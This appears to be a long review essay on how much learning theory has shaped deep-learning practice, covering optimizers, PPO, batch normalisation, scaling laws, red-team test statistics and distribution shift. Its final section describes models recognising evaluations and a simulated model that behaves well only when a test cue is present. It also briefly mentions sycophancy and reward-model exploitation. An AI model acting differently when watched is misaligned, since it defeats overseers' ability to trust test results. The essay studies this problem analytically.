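Reasoning from the formula still has limits. In a mixture-of-experts model, AdamW tends to move rarely used experts less, which helps heavily used experts get used even more. Muon gives every expert an update of about the same size, so it was expected to even out the load. *Muon Makes the First Mixture-of-Experts Layer Harder to Balance* (2026) started from that expectation but found that Muon made the load less even in the first layer.

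Simon and colleagues list "theoretically motivated optimizers" among the ways theory already helps practitioners. That seems fair for Shampoo and Muon, since it is hard to imagine anyone finding their matrix operations by blind trial and error. As with μP, the gain is almost entirely in capabilities.

### Convex theory and learning-rate schedules

Engineers also change the learning rate during training. A common schedule, found by experiment, follows a cosine curve down towards zero. A newer one, also found by experiment, holds the rate constant and lowers it only in a final "cooldown", during which the loss drops suddenly.

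*The Surprising Agreement Between Convex Optimization Theory and Learning-Rate Scheduling* (Schaipp, Hägele and colleagues, 2025) compares real loss curves with a convex optimization bound that Defazio and colleagues proved in 2023. The bound has the same shape as the curves, including the sudden drop during the cooldown. It also correctly implies that the cosine schedule needs about twice the peak learning rate of the newer schedule, which holds the rate constant before the cooldown. With a constant rate throughout, the bound after T steps is proportional to √(1 + H)/√T, where H grows like the logarithm of T. A cooldown removes the logarithm. Over 100,000 steps, a cooldown in the last fifth of training cuts the factor multiplying 1/√T from about 3.6 to about 2.7.

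They then used the bound to choose settings. If an engineer has tuned the learning rate for 50,000 steps and decides to train for 100,000, the bound implies that she should cut the rate to 52.5% of its old value for the added steps. On models with 124 million and 210 million parameters, such cuts lowered the loss by about 0.01. Getting the same improvement by training longer would have taken 6% to 7% more steps.

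Here theory explained a practice and then improved it slightly. But the bound covers plain gradient descent on convex losses, while the networks are non-convex and were trained with AdamW. Schaipp and colleagues say they can't explain why the bound matches real training so well. The match also depends on the choice of theorem, because a more standard convex bound produces curves that look nothing like the real ones.

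### Small steps in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a system tries actions and receives rewards. Its policy gives the probability of each action in each situation. An engineer can use data from the current policy to estimate which changes would help, but a changed policy will lead to different situations, where those estimates may be wrong.

Kakade and Langford tackled this problem in *Approximately Optimal Approximate Reinforcement Learning* (2002). (This is the same Langford who wrote the tutorial on prediction bounds.) Suppose the data suggest a better policy. Instead of switching to it, the system follows it with probability α and keeps to the old one otherwise. They proved that

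true improvement ≥ αG − cα²

where G is the gain estimated from the old data and c is a constant that depends on the problem. If G is 1 and c is 50, an α of 0.01 guarantees an improvement of 0.005, and an α above 0.02 guarantees nothing. A small enough step always helps.

Mixing policies is awkward with neural networks. *Trust Region Policy Optimization* (TRPO), by Schulman, Levine and colleagues (2015), extended the theorem to any change of policy and measured the size of the change by KL divergence, which also appears in PAC-Bayes bounds. The theorem subtracts a penalty for divergence. If each step of delay reduces a reward's value by 1%, this penalty is the divergence multiplied by 39,600 times the largest possible advantage of one action over the policy's average. Even in the best case, the theorem can then guarantee an improvement only if the divergence is below about 0.00001. Steps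 that small would make training far too slow, so TRPO's experiments allowed a divergence of 0.01. They also limited the average divergence across situations, although the theorem requires a limit on the largest.

TRPO had therefore already lost the guarantee, but it still checked the size of each step. Two years later, *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* introduced PPO, which removed most of that procedure. PPO computes the ratio between an action's new and old probabilities and stops rewarding changes once the ratio leaves a narrow range, typically 0.8 to 1.2. If a good action had a probability of 10%, the system gains nothing in that update by raising it above 12%. The probability can still go higher, because updates for other actions also affect it. Engineers adopted PPO because it was simple and worked well.

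Even PPO's clipping may contribute less to its performance than people think. *Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) found that most of PPO's advantage over TRPO came from details of the code, such as rescaling the rewards.

PPO later became a standard way of training language models from human feedback. In *Training Language Models to Follow Instructions with Human Feedback*, Ouyang and colleagues (2022) had people rank a model's answers and trained a second model, the reward model, to predict the rankings. They then used PPO to train the language model to score well with the reward model. People preferred answers from the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model to those from the original GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters. DeepSeek trained its R1 reasoning model with GRPO, which estimates advantages differently but keeps PPO's clipped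 ratio.

Engineers would probably have learned to take small steps anyway, since large ones visibly ruin a policy. The theorem gave them a precise account of what goes wrong and a quantity to limit. This line of work has helped both safety and capabilities, because developers use the same algorithms to make models follow instructions and get better at mathematics. Restoring the guarantee would have limited safety value, because it would guarantee a higher score from the reward model, which a model can earn by exploiting the reward model's mistakes.

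### Batch normalisation

Sometimes the method came with an explanation instead of a theorem, and the explanation turned out to be wrong. Ioffe and Szegedy introduced batch normalisation in 2015. For each unit in a network, it subtracts the unit's average over the current batch of examples, divides by its standard deviation, then applies a learned scale and shift. On ImageNet, a network trained this way matched the accuracy of a leading network in one-fourteenth of the training steps.

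Ioffe and Szegedy attributed the improvement to a reduction in "internal covariate shift". When the early layers of a network change, the distribution of inputs to the later layers changes too, so the later layers have to keep adjusting. Normalisation was supposed to hold the distributions steady. The explanation sounded plausible, and many people repeated it.

Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues tested whether batch normalisation helps by stabilising the distributions of layer inputs in *How Does Batch Normalization Help Optimization?* (2018). They trained an image classifier without batch normalisation, with it, and with random noise added after each normalisation. The noise's mean and variance changed at every step, which restored the instability that batch normalisation was supposed to remove. The noisy network's distributions were less stable than the unnormalised network's, but it trained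 almost as fast as the ordinary normalised network and clearly faster than the unnormalised one.

They also measured the shift more directly, by checking how much a layer's gradient changed after the earlier layers had moved. Batch normalisation often failed to reduce this change. They argue that normalisation helps by making the loss smoother, so that a gradient stays reliable over a longer step, and they supported this with measurements and some theorems. These findings did not change what engineers did. Transformers generally use related methods that normalise within a single example, and engineers chose those because they worked.

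### The alchemy debate

In December 2017, before that experiment appeared, Ali Rahimi of Google gave a speech at NIPS, where he and Ben Recht, a co-author of the random-label paper, had won an award for a ten-year-old paper on kernel methods. Rahimi said that machine learning had become alchemy, and batch normalisation was one of his main examples. He complained that everyone kept saying it reduced internal covariate shift, but nobody had shown that this was why training sped up, or even defined the term properly.

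Rahimi granted that alchemy had produced useful things. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) summarises his charge that researchers were relying on more and more tricks that worked well but they understood very poorly. He wanted simple experiments as much as theorems. The news report *Google AI Expert* says that he and several colleagues proposed the following year, among other things, removing the parts of an algorithm one at a time to see whether it still works.

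LeCun, then at Facebook, objected within days, as Synced (2017) reported. In *My take on Ali Rahimi's "Test of Time" award talk at NIPS*, he called the comparison insulting and wrong. He argued that working artefacts have almost always come before the theory that explains them, as the telescope came before optics and radio came before information theory. He thought theorists naturally prefer simple problems and take up a complicated one only when it has become important in practice. He also warned that demanding proofs could make researchers give up good methods, as he believes they once did with neural networks.

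The history of optimisers mostly supports LeCun on that last point. An engineer who insisted on a valid convergence proof would have given up Adam for no obvious benefit. LeCun's historical rule is less reliable, because the regret bound behind AdaGrad and the theorem behind TRPO came before the tools themselves. Batch normalisation supports Rahimi, because the false explanation stood for three years even though any well-equipped group could have run the refuting experiment in 2015.

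LeCun was mainly defending the freedom to invent, while Rahimi worried about where people would use the inventions. He thought alchemy was fine for a photo-sharing service but not for systems that affect health care or public debate. If Adam fails, the engineer sees it in the loss curve and loses some computing time. A medical system that fails only on unusual patients may give no such warning, and its developers could spend much longer than three years believing a wrong explanation of why it works.

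## Are scaling laws a product of theory?

Developers have to decide how large a model to train and how much text to train it on, and most base that decision on scaling laws. A scaling law is a formula, usually fitted to measurements, for how a model's loss falls as the model, its training data or its computing budget grows. It is typically a power law, in which each doubling cuts the loss by the same proportion. Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020) found in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* that doubling the number of parameters cut the loss by about 5%, as long as the model had plenty of data.

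### From Bell Labs to language models

Engineers were extrapolating in this way long before large language models. At Bell Labs, Cortes, Jackel and colleagues (1993), in *Learning Curves*, wanted to know whether a new network for reading digits was worth three weeks of training. (Vapnik was a co-author too, two years before his bets with Jackel.) They modelled the errors of a classifier trained on l examples as

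test error = a + b/l^α

training error = a − b/l^α

The two sum to 2a and differ by 2b/l^α, and the difference is a straight line on logarithmic axes. A few small training runs are therefore enough to estimate a, b and α. They used three measurements on smaller training sets to predict that, with all 60,000 examples, the new network's error would be less than half the old one's. They then trained the new network on the full set, and the result agreed well with the prediction.

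Cortes and colleagues said their method was "not just heuristic", because physicists had used statistical mechanics to derive power laws of this form for simple classifiers, with an exponent α between 1/2 and 1. In *Large Scale Simulations for Learning Curves*, Müller, Finke and colleagues tested what they called "universal asymptotic scaling laws", which Amari and others had proposed. In small simulated networks with many training examples, the error after t examples was proportional to 1/t, as predicted. So theorists had derived the general shape of the curve before anyone needed it for large models.

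Theory was much less successful at predicting the exponent. In *Deep Learning Scaling is Predictable, Empirically*, Hestness, Narang and colleagues (2017) used roughly 50 years of GPU time to measure learning curves in translation, language modelling, image classification and speech recognition, and found power laws in all four. Most theories implied an exponent of 0.5 or 1, but the measured ones were between 0.07 and 0.35. Halving the error takes four times as much data with an exponent of 0.5, but about 225 times as much with the 0.128 they measured for translation. Better architectures lowered the whole curve but didn't make it steeper.

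Kaplan and his colleagues, most of them at OpenAI, measured how loss depends on model size, data and computing power. They wrote that they had no solid theoretical understanding of any of their scaling laws. They compared the laws to the ideal gas law and hoped that someone would find the "statistical mechanics" underneath, which is roughly what learning mechanics now aims to provide. They concluded that "big models may be more important than big data" and advised developers to use most of any extra computing power to make models larger. With ten times the computing power, they recommended making the model about 5.5 times larger and training it on only 1.8 times as much text.

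### The Chinchilla formula

Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, came to a different conclusion. They trained more than 400 language models and fitted this formula to the results:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss in nats per token, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The fitted values were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28.

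The three terms come from an older way of splitting up a learner's error. E is the loss of a perfect predictor, which is above zero because the next word in a text can't be predicted with certainty. A/N^α is the approximation error, the gap between the perfect predictor and the best function in the hypothesis class (here, all transformers with N parameters). B/D^β is the estimation error, the extra loss from learning from a limited sample, plus the extra loss from stopping after a single pass through it.

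Vapnik's structural risk minimisation involves a similar trade-off, but its penalty for limited data grows with the capacity of the hypothesis class. In the Chinchilla formula, that penalty depends only on the number of training tokens, D, so a larger model never does worse on the same data. Under the formula, the reason to limit model size is the cost of compute rather than overfitting.

Hoffmann and colleagues also cite theoretical results, for two-layer networks and for gradient-based training, that suggest an exponent of about 1/2 for both terms. But they measured 0.34 and 0.28. So they took the form of the equation from theory and all five numbers from experiments.

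They tested their conclusions by training a new model, Chinchilla, with the same amount of computation as an existing model called Gopher. Putting both models into the formula gives:

| | Gopher | Chinchilla |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion |
| Training tokens | 300 billion | 1.4 trillion |
| Loss due to limited size | 0.052 | 0.083 |
| Loss due to limited data | 0.251 | 0.163 |
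| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 |
| Measured score on MMLU | 60.0% | 67.6% |

Most of Gopher's avoidable loss came from training on too little text. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on nearly every task and took a quarter of the compute to run.

Kaplan and colleagues went wrong partly because they used the same learning-rate schedule for every run and read off losses partway through. A model's loss partway through a long schedule is higher than it would have been if the schedule had been set to end there, because the learning rate hasn't come down yet. Short runs therefore looked worse than they should have, which distorted the estimated value of extra data.

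### Dividing a computing budget

Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, two to compute the prediction and four to compute the gradients. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens therefore takes C ≈ 6ND operations. Chinchilla used 20 tokens per parameter, which became the standard rule of thumb. For a training run of 10²⁴ operations, substituting D = 20N gives 120N² = 10²⁴, so N is about 91 billion parameters and D is about 1.8 trillion tokens.

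The ratio stays the same as the budget grows only if the two exponents are equal. For a given C, the loss is lowest when N is proportional to C^(β/(α+β)) and D to C^(α/(α+β)). If α = β, both grow as the square root of C, so the best use of a budget 100 times larger is to train a model ten times larger on ten times the data. The fitted exponents are close to equal, so a budget 100 times larger raises the ratio by only a little over half.

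The recommended ratio of training tokens to parameters is sensitive to small errors in the fit. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated the best allocation in three ways. For a model with 67 billion parameters, two of these gave 1.5 and 1.7 trillion tokens, but the third, a fitted formula, gave 4.1 trillion. *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), a replication attempt, disputes the formula's fitted values and their narrow reported margins of error. The famous ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is closer to the first two estimates.

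Developers now depart from the rule. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) gives about 1,900 tokens per parameter for Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion parameters. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, the ratio of training data to active parameters in models with downloadable weights has roughly tripled each year since 2022. Larger models tend to stay closer to the rule. Epoch AI's *training tokens per parameter* dataset lists 96 for Qwen2-72B and 26 for Nemotron-4 340B.

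The main reason is that the Chinchilla calculation counts only the compute used for training. Llama 3 8B took about 7.3 × 10²³ operations to train. At 20 tokens per parameter, the same compute could have trained a model with about 78 billion parameters and probably a lower loss, but generating each word would have taken nearly ten times as much compute. For a model with millions of users, the smaller one is the better choice. *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal* (2026) adds that the case for small models is even stronger when developers have a model attempt each problem many times.

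### What the laws predict well and badly

Scaling laws are good at predicting loss. *Skaling* (Videau, Youbi-Idrissi et al., 2026) tested the Chinchilla formula on two sets of training runs. The formula's average error was below 1% for models within the range of sizes and data used to fit it. For the largest models, well outside that range, the error was 2.5% on one set and 5.2% on the other. The formula is least accurate when a model has far too little data for its size or far too much, as heavily overtrained models like Llama 3 8B do. Videau and colleagues raised the sum of the formula's last two terms, A/N^α and B/D^β, to a fitted power, where N is model size and D is the amount of data. This makes the benefit of extra data depend on model size, and it cut the errors for the largest models to 2.3% and 0.7%, respectively.

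Most of the loss is the unavoidable E, so an error of a few per cent can be as large as the difference between two models. The predicted losses of Gopher and Chinchilla, for example, differ by less than 3%. Errors can also accumulate in the recommendations. At the largest compute budgets, the two formulas that Videau and colleagues compared imply token-to-parameter ratios that differ by a factor of 100.

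Particular abilities are much harder to predict. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) reanalysed existing data and found that task performance closely followed a simple trend in only 39% of cases. Seemingly harmless changes to the experiment could change the trend completely. *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* (2026) reports that some tasks improve steadily with scale while others level off or get worse, even though the average is smooth. It proposes training another neural network to make the forecasts, which beat a standard curve by 44% across 66 tasks. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026), a review, finds that loss tracks ability as long as the training data stays the same. This is a serious restriction because developers often change their data.

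Loss is an even poorer guide to whether a model behaves safely. Chinchilla predicted text better than Gopher, but an automatic classifier rated their unprompted writing as almost equally toxic (0.087 and 0.081 on a scale from 0 to 1). *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites findings that larger models were more inclined to tell users what they want to hear (sycophancy) and easier to corrupt with poisoned training data.

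The same paper proposes measuring a separate scaling law for each type of failure, showing how the effort needed to keep that failure at a fixed level grows with model size. Its first measurement covers text classifiers trained to resist adversarial inputs. The computing power needed to reach a fixed level of robustness grew as N^0.60, where N is model size, with a 95% interval of 0.42 to 0.78 for the exponent. A model ten times larger would need about four times as much computing power for its defence, which is less than the growth in the computing power needed to train it. This is encouraging, but it covers only one kind of attack on one family of models, so we shouldn't assume that deception follows a similar curve.

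### Can theory predict the exponents?

A theory that predicted the exponents in advance would tell developers how much they stood to gain from more data before they collected any. Cagnetta, Raventós and colleagues (2026), in *Deriving neural scaling laws from the statistics of natural language*, have come closest, for the data exponent. Their argument has three steps:

1. Words far apart in a text are less strongly related. The correlation between tokens n places apart falls roughly as n^(−β), where this β is a property of the text, unrelated to the one in the Chinchilla formula.
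2. A sample of P tokens contains random noise of about 1/√P, which hides any weaker correlation. The model can therefore use context only up to a distance of about P^(1/(2β)).
3. Longer context makes the next token easier to predict, and the remaining avoidable uncertainty falls as n^(−γ). Substituting the distance from step 2 gives a loss that falls as P^(−γ/(2β)).

For TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, the measured values were γ = 0.325 and β = 0.88, which give a predicted exponent of 0.185. For a set of Wikipedia articles, the predicted exponent was 0.141. Both predictions agreed well with the learning curves of small transformers. However, the relevant context in these tests was only a few tens of tokens, and large models use far more. Also, γ was estimated from the losses of trained models, so an engineer can't yet calculate the exponent from the text alone.

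Liu and Gore (2026) argue in *Neural Scaling Universality* that the exponents barely depend on the text. In their account, the last step of a language model, which turns scores into probabilities, makes the gradients shrink as the model becomes more certain, so the loss falls in inverse proportion to the cube root of training time. They also argue that the loss due to limited size falls in proportion to 1/width and 1/depth. The number of parameters, N, grows as width² × depth, so if width and depth grow together, each is proportional to N^(1/3). Both exponents in the Chinchilla formula would then be 1/3. The published values were 0.34 and 0.28, and a refit of the second gave 0.37.

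The match is good, but Liu and Gore knew these values when they proposed the theory, and they left out models with too little training. *Emergent One-Third Scaling Law as Attention Tries to Concentrate* (2026), which develops the same idea in toy models, calls the agreement preliminary. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) describes the opposite pattern, with measured exponents that seem to depend more on the data than on the architecture. The two theories may partly describe different situations, since Cagnetta and colleagues studied small, fixed datasets and Liu and Gore mostly studied models trained on each text once. But *On the origin of neural scaling laws* (2026) found scaling laws even in data without power-law correlations, so the statistics of language can't be the whole explanation.

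Rigorous proofs of scaling laws cover only linear regression, models with fixed random features and, recently, some shallow networks. In *Exact Scaling Laws for a Random-Features Bigram Model*, Enoch and Dohmatob (2026) derive the usual form of the law for a toy model that predicts each word from the previous one. They say that first-principles explanations remain limited even in simple settings. No theory yet reliably predicts the exponents for a new large model.

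### How much credit does theory deserve?

Simon and colleagues count scaling laws among the ways theory already helps practitioners. This overstates theory's role unless "theory" includes careful measurement. Physicists derived the general shape of learning curves, and statisticians split error into approximation and estimation error. But the exponents they expected were wrong for real networks. An engineer who had never read their work could have plotted loss against model size and seen a straight line, and companies about to spend millions on a training run had good reason to make that plot.

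Scaling-law measurements changed practice more than almost any theorem in the field, even when they were wrong. In the two years after Kaplan and colleagues' paper, developers built models with up to 530 billion parameters and trained most of them on about 300 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that these models were far too large for the compute used to train them, and their correction led developers to train smaller models on much more data.

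Both papers mainly helped developers get more capability for their money, and the first practical use of the language-model laws was to plan larger models. Safety researchers can use the same forecasts as a warning that a stronger model is coming, but they can't determine from a forecast of average loss which dangerous abilities the model will have.

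## What can theory promise about rare failures and unfamiliar conditions?

Scaling laws and most of the bounds covered so far concern averages, which can hide rare disasters. If a system fails badly once in a million uses and people use it a hundred million times a day, it fails badly a hundred times a day. To rule this out, a developer needs evidence about failures too rare to show up in ordinary tests, under conditions that may differ from those of the tests.

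### How many clean tests are enough?

Suppose a system fails each test independently with probability p. The chance that it passes n tests in a row is (1 − p)^n, or about e^(−np) for small p, which falls to 5% when np is about 3. So a developer who has seen no failures in n tests can say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. Certifying a failure rate below one in a million at that confidence takes about three million tests with no failures, or about 4.7 million with one failure.

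Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, applied the rule to eight public test suites for AI models. One of them, AdvBench, has 520 prompts. If a model gives no harmful answers, its rate of harmful answers to such prompts is at most 0.57%. For the largest suite, which has 2,100 questions, the limit would be 0.14%.

| True failure rate | Clean tests needed to rule it out | Chance that 2,100 tests miss it |
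| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 in 100 | about 300 | under 0.1% |
| 1 in 1,000 | about 3,000 | 12% |
| 1 in 10,000 | about 30,000 | 81% |
| 1 in 100,000 | about 300,000 | 98% |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | about 3 million | 99.8% |

These suites are therefore large enough to test for common harms but far too small to test for rare catastrophic ones. The table also slightly overstates what the suites can show, because it assumes independent tests, and test writers often produce many prompts from one template. Under a standard correction that Kaur cites, 520 prompts in families of ten, with a correlation of 0.1 within each family, carry about as much information as 274 independent ones.

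Skilled testers can do better than random sampling by searching for failures. Kaur imagines a campaign that would have a 90% chance of making an unsafe model misbehave and a 10% chance of making an acceptable one misbehave. If the campaign finds nothing, the odds that the model is unsafe fall by a factor of nine. A developer using random prompts would need about 4,400 of them, with no failures, to get equally strong evidence that the failure rate is 1 in 2,000 rather than 1 in 1,000. But the developer has to know that the campaign succeeds 90% of the time, which means trying it on a model known to have the flaw, and no such model exists for a kind of failure that nobody has seen yet.

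*Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) addresses these unseen failures. As with Valiant's urn of marbles, the problem is to estimate how likely the next draw is to be of a type that hasn't come up yet. The classic Good–Turing estimate of this probability is the number of types seen exactly once divided by the number of draws. If 20 kinds of failure have each appeared once in 1,000 tasks, the next task has roughly a 2% chance of producing a new kind.

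Li and colleagues developed an upper limit on the chance of a new kind of failure that a developer can check after every test, stopping as soon as it is low enough. An ordinary 95% limit doesn't allow this, because each extra check is another opportunity for the limit to be too low by luck. They tried the method on about 5,000 recorded sessions of coding agents, with 538 kinds of failure. On average, it took 3,045 sessions to certify that the chance of a new kind was below 10%. That could help a developer decide when to end a beta test, but 10% is still far above one in a million.

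### Why nobody can sample the conditions of use

All these limits assume that the tests are a random sample of the conditions of use, or differ from them in a known way. But most of those conditions don't exist before release. Users will find new tasks for the system, and attackers will look for whatever the testers missed. Even beta testers may use it differently from the general public.

Researchers can correct for a known difference between tests and real use. If medical questions make up 10% of the tests but only 1% of real use, each failure on a medical question should count as a tenth of a failure. Li and colleagues extend their method this way, provided the ratio between the two shares is known and never too large. They call the problem hopeless when the failure rate can change arbitrarily from one test to the next, because past tests then carry no information about the future.

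A failure might be confined to inputs that almost never appear in tests but come up constantly in use. Kaur points out that finding no failures in a test therefore puts no limit on the failure rate in use, unless one assumes something about how the test inputs relate to those in use. Kaur also compared two benchmarks with 9,089 real chatbot queries and found that the benchmark prompts resembled one another more than three times as closely as they resembled the queries. The difference is unsurprising because the benchmark prompts imitate attackers, and it doesn't show how well they represent real attacks. Kaur knows of no large public collection of such attacks.

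A developer could instead keep training the system on the cases it meets in use, as in online learning. *Learning Theory*, a research agenda from the UK AI Security Institute, notes that this gives only an average-case regret bound, so single errors could still occur. For example, an average regret of one in a million allows a thousand disasters in a billion actions.

### A bound for changed conditions

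Learning theorists do have a theorem about distribution shift. Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2009), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, considered a learner with labelled examples from one domain, the source, who wants to classify examples from another, the target. One of their examples is a spam filter trained on existing users' email and then given to a new user. Leaving aside a margin for sampling error, every classifier in the hypothesis class satisfies

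target error ≤ source error + ½d + λ

The source error is the share of the existing users' email that the filter gets wrong.

The divergence, d, measures how much the two domains differ with respect to this hypothesis class. Any two classifiers in the class disagree on some fraction of the existing users' email and some fraction of the new user's. The largest difference between these two fractions, over all pairs of classifiers, is ½d. Estimating d requires no labels, because it depends only on whether classifiers agree. In practice, engineers approximate d by training a classifier to tell the two domains apart, with better performance indicating a larger divergence.

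The last term, λ, is the smallest sum of source error and target error that any classifier in the class can achieve. If λ is large, no classifier in the class has low error on both domains.

To prove the bound, we compare our filter with the ideal classifier, the one that achieves λ. If our filter misclassifies one of the new user's emails, either the ideal classifier does too or the two disagree. Their rate of disagreement differs by at most ½d between the new user's email and the existing users' email. On the existing users' email, they disagree only where one of them is wrong, so their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their error rates. Adding ½d and the ideal classifier's error rate on the new user's email to that sum gives the bound. With a source error of 2%, a ½d of 5 percentage points and a λ of 3%, the filter misclassifies at most 10% of the new user's email.

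Nobody can measure λ without labels from the target. Two new users might receive identical email, 30% of it newsletters, which one of them wants and the other considers spam. Their unlabelled data are the same, so the source error and the divergence are too. Yet any filter must get at least 15% of the email wrong for one of them, and only their own labels could show which. Once a developer has enough target labels to estimate λ, she can use them as a held-out test and no longer needs the bound.

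Ben-David and colleagues were mostly interested in cases where λ is small, which is reasonable for spam, since people largely agree on what it is. For large neural networks, the bound also has the weaknesses of the older bounds. A very flexible class may contain two functions that disagree on every target example and no source example, which makes ½d equal to 1 and the bound vacuous. Even with a VC dimension of only 1,000 and a million unlabelled examples from each domain, the margin for sampling error is 68 percentage points.

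### Training networks to ignore the domain

The bound nevertheless led to a new algorithm. Ganin, Ustinova and colleagues (2015), in *Domain-Adversarial Training of Neural Networks*, reasoned that if a network's internal features looked the same in both domains, the divergence would be small. Their method needs labelled source examples and unlabelled target examples, and it works as follows:

1. The early layers turn each input into a list of features.
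2. A label predictor uses the features to classify the source examples. Training improves the predictor and the features together, as usual.
3. A domain classifier uses the same features to guess which domain each example came from, and training makes it as good at this as possible.
4. The gradient from the domain classifier passes back to the early layers with its sign reversed, so they change in whatever way makes the domains harder to tell apart.

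The method can work well. Ganin and colleagues used it to train a network on synthetic house numbers, then tested the network on photographs of real ones. The method closed almost 80% of the accuracy gap between training on synthetic images alone and training with labels for the photographs.

The results on text fit the theory less well. In twelve tests of transfer between types of Amazon product review, such as from books to kitchen appliances, the network averaged 76.3% accuracy with the domain classifier and 76.1% without it. An older technique, which learns features by reconstructing corrupted inputs, raised the ordinary network's average to 80.3%, even though it made the domains easier to tell apart. Ganin and colleagues acknowledged that this seems to contradict the theory. The result is consistent with the theorem, which gives only an upper limit, but it suggests that the divergence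 can be a poor guide to which features will transfer.

One problem is that changing the features also changes λ, as *Domain Adversarial Neural Networks for Domain Generalization* (2021) points out. *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation* (2019) shows how harmful this can be, using an example with one numeric input. In one version of its example, source inputs lie between −1 and 0 and are positive above −½, while target inputs lie between 1 and 2 and are positive below 1½. A classifier that says "positive" between −½ and 1½ is always right. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input makes both domains fill the range from 0 to 1. The two sets of inputs are now indistinguishable, but the positives are in the upper half for the source and the lower half for the target. A classifier that is perfect on the source therefore gets every target example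 wrong.

### Looking for stable patterns

Invariant risk minimisation (IRM) tries to do without any data from the target. *Invariant Risk Minimization* (Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues, 2019) illustrates the problem with pictures of cows and camels. Most of the cows stand on grass and most of the camels on sand, so a network can do well in training by relying on the background, and then it fails on a cow at the beach. Engineers normally shuffle all their data together, but IRM keeps data from different places or times in separate environments and looks for patterns that are equally reliable in all of them.

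Suppose 80% of the cows in one country's pictures and 90% in another's stand on grass, and camels stand on sand at the same rates. A network that relies on the background might learn to assign "cow" a probability of 85% when it detects grass, which is too high for the first country and too low for the second. A network that relies on the animal's shape can have the right confidence in both countries, if shape is equally informative in both.

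IRM detects the conflict by imagining that someone multiplies the network's output by a number, w, which starts at 1. If a slightly different w would lower the error in some environment, the output isn't the best one for that environment. Training therefore minimises

the sum over environments of: error + k × (slope of the error as w changes, at w = 1)²

where k sets the strength of the penalty. With the background-based network, the first country's error would fall if w were a little lower and the second's if it were a little higher, so both slopes add to the penalty.

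In *The Risks of Invariant Risk Minimization* (2020), Rosenfeld, Ravikumar and Risteski proved that IRM can fail for linear models unless there are more training environments than misleading features. A photograph may have thousands of misleading features, but most datasets have only a handful of environments. They also showed that a more flexible model can bring the IRM penalty close to zero in training and still rely on misleading features when conditions change enough.

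### DomainBed

By 2020, researchers had published dozens of methods for coping with new domains, but had tested them on different data with different amounts of tuning. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, who had both also worked on IRM, built a common test called DomainBed in *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (2020). They compared nine methods on seven image datasets, including photographs and sketches of the same objects, and pictures of animals. Each time, they kept one domain out of training and tested on it. They gave every method the same number of tuning attempts and trained 45,900 networks in all.

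The table gives accuracy on the unseen domains for four of the methods. CORAL matches the averages and correlations of the features across the training domains. In the coloured digits dataset, colour is the kind of misleading clue that IRM should learn to ignore.

| Method | All datasets, tuned on training domains | All datasets, tuned with test-domain labels | Coloured digits, tuned on training domains | Coloured digits, tuned with test-domain labels |
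| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain training | 67.0% | 68.9% | 52.0% | 58.5% |
| CORAL | 67.2% | 69.1% | 51.7% | 57.6% |
| Domain-adversarial | 66.4% | 68.2% | 51.5% | 58.3% |
| IRM | 66.0% | 69.2% | 51.8% | 70.2% |

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz found that no method beat plain training by more than a percentage point on average, however they tuned it. Plain training also beat the best published results on the four datasets where they made the comparison. They suspected the main reasons were a larger network, careful tuning and data augmentation, which engineers were already using to improve ordinary accuracy.

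IRM did have a clear advantage on the coloured digits, but only when tuned with labels from the test domain. λ requires the same information, which an engineer facing unfamiliar conditions doesn't have. *Domain Generalization without Excess Empirical Risk* (2023) suggests that the results were also disappointing because the penalties make networks fit their training data less well.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz concluded that each method relies on an untestable assumption about what stays the same across domains. Recent theory hasn't removed the need for such an assumption. *Learning to Test* (2026) studies systems whose behaviour unfolds over time, and assumes that the tester has observed them under baseline conditions and knows which conditions they will meet in use. It proves that this information still can't determine how a system will behave in use, because two systems can act identically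 under the baseline conditions and differ only under conditions where nobody has observed them. Researchers can prove more about narrow kinds of shift, such as the small input changes that certified robustness covers.

### When the model can recognise a test

The shift between tests and use comes from outside a spam filter, but a language model can add to the shift by recognising tests and behaving differently in them. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed twelve models 413 transcripts from evaluations and 333 from real use, and asked which were which. They scored the answers by AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89, where guessing gives 0.5, and in each commercial family the newest model did best.

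The divergence d in the domain adaptation bound is large when some function in the hypothesis class can tell the two domains apart, and here the model itself can tell tests from real use. An AUROC of 0.89 implies that some cut-off flags test transcripts at least 53 percentage points more often than real ones. If the hypothesis class includes that rule, ½d is at least 0.53, and the bound can't guarantee an error rate in use below 53%, even if the model passes every test. The model may recognise tests and still behave just as well in use, but the test results can't show whether it does.

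*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) illustrates the problem with two simulated models. The first failed 9 of 100,000 simulated tests, and the second failed 8. The second was built to behave well only when it detected a cue that was present in every test. In simulated use, where the cue was sometimes missing, the first model failed 0.024% of the time and the second failed 48.4% of the time. From the test results, a tester would have concluded with 95% confidence that the second model's failure rate was below about 0.014%, but its failure rate in use was more than 3,000 times that. More tests of the same kind would have increased the tester's confidence without exposing the error.

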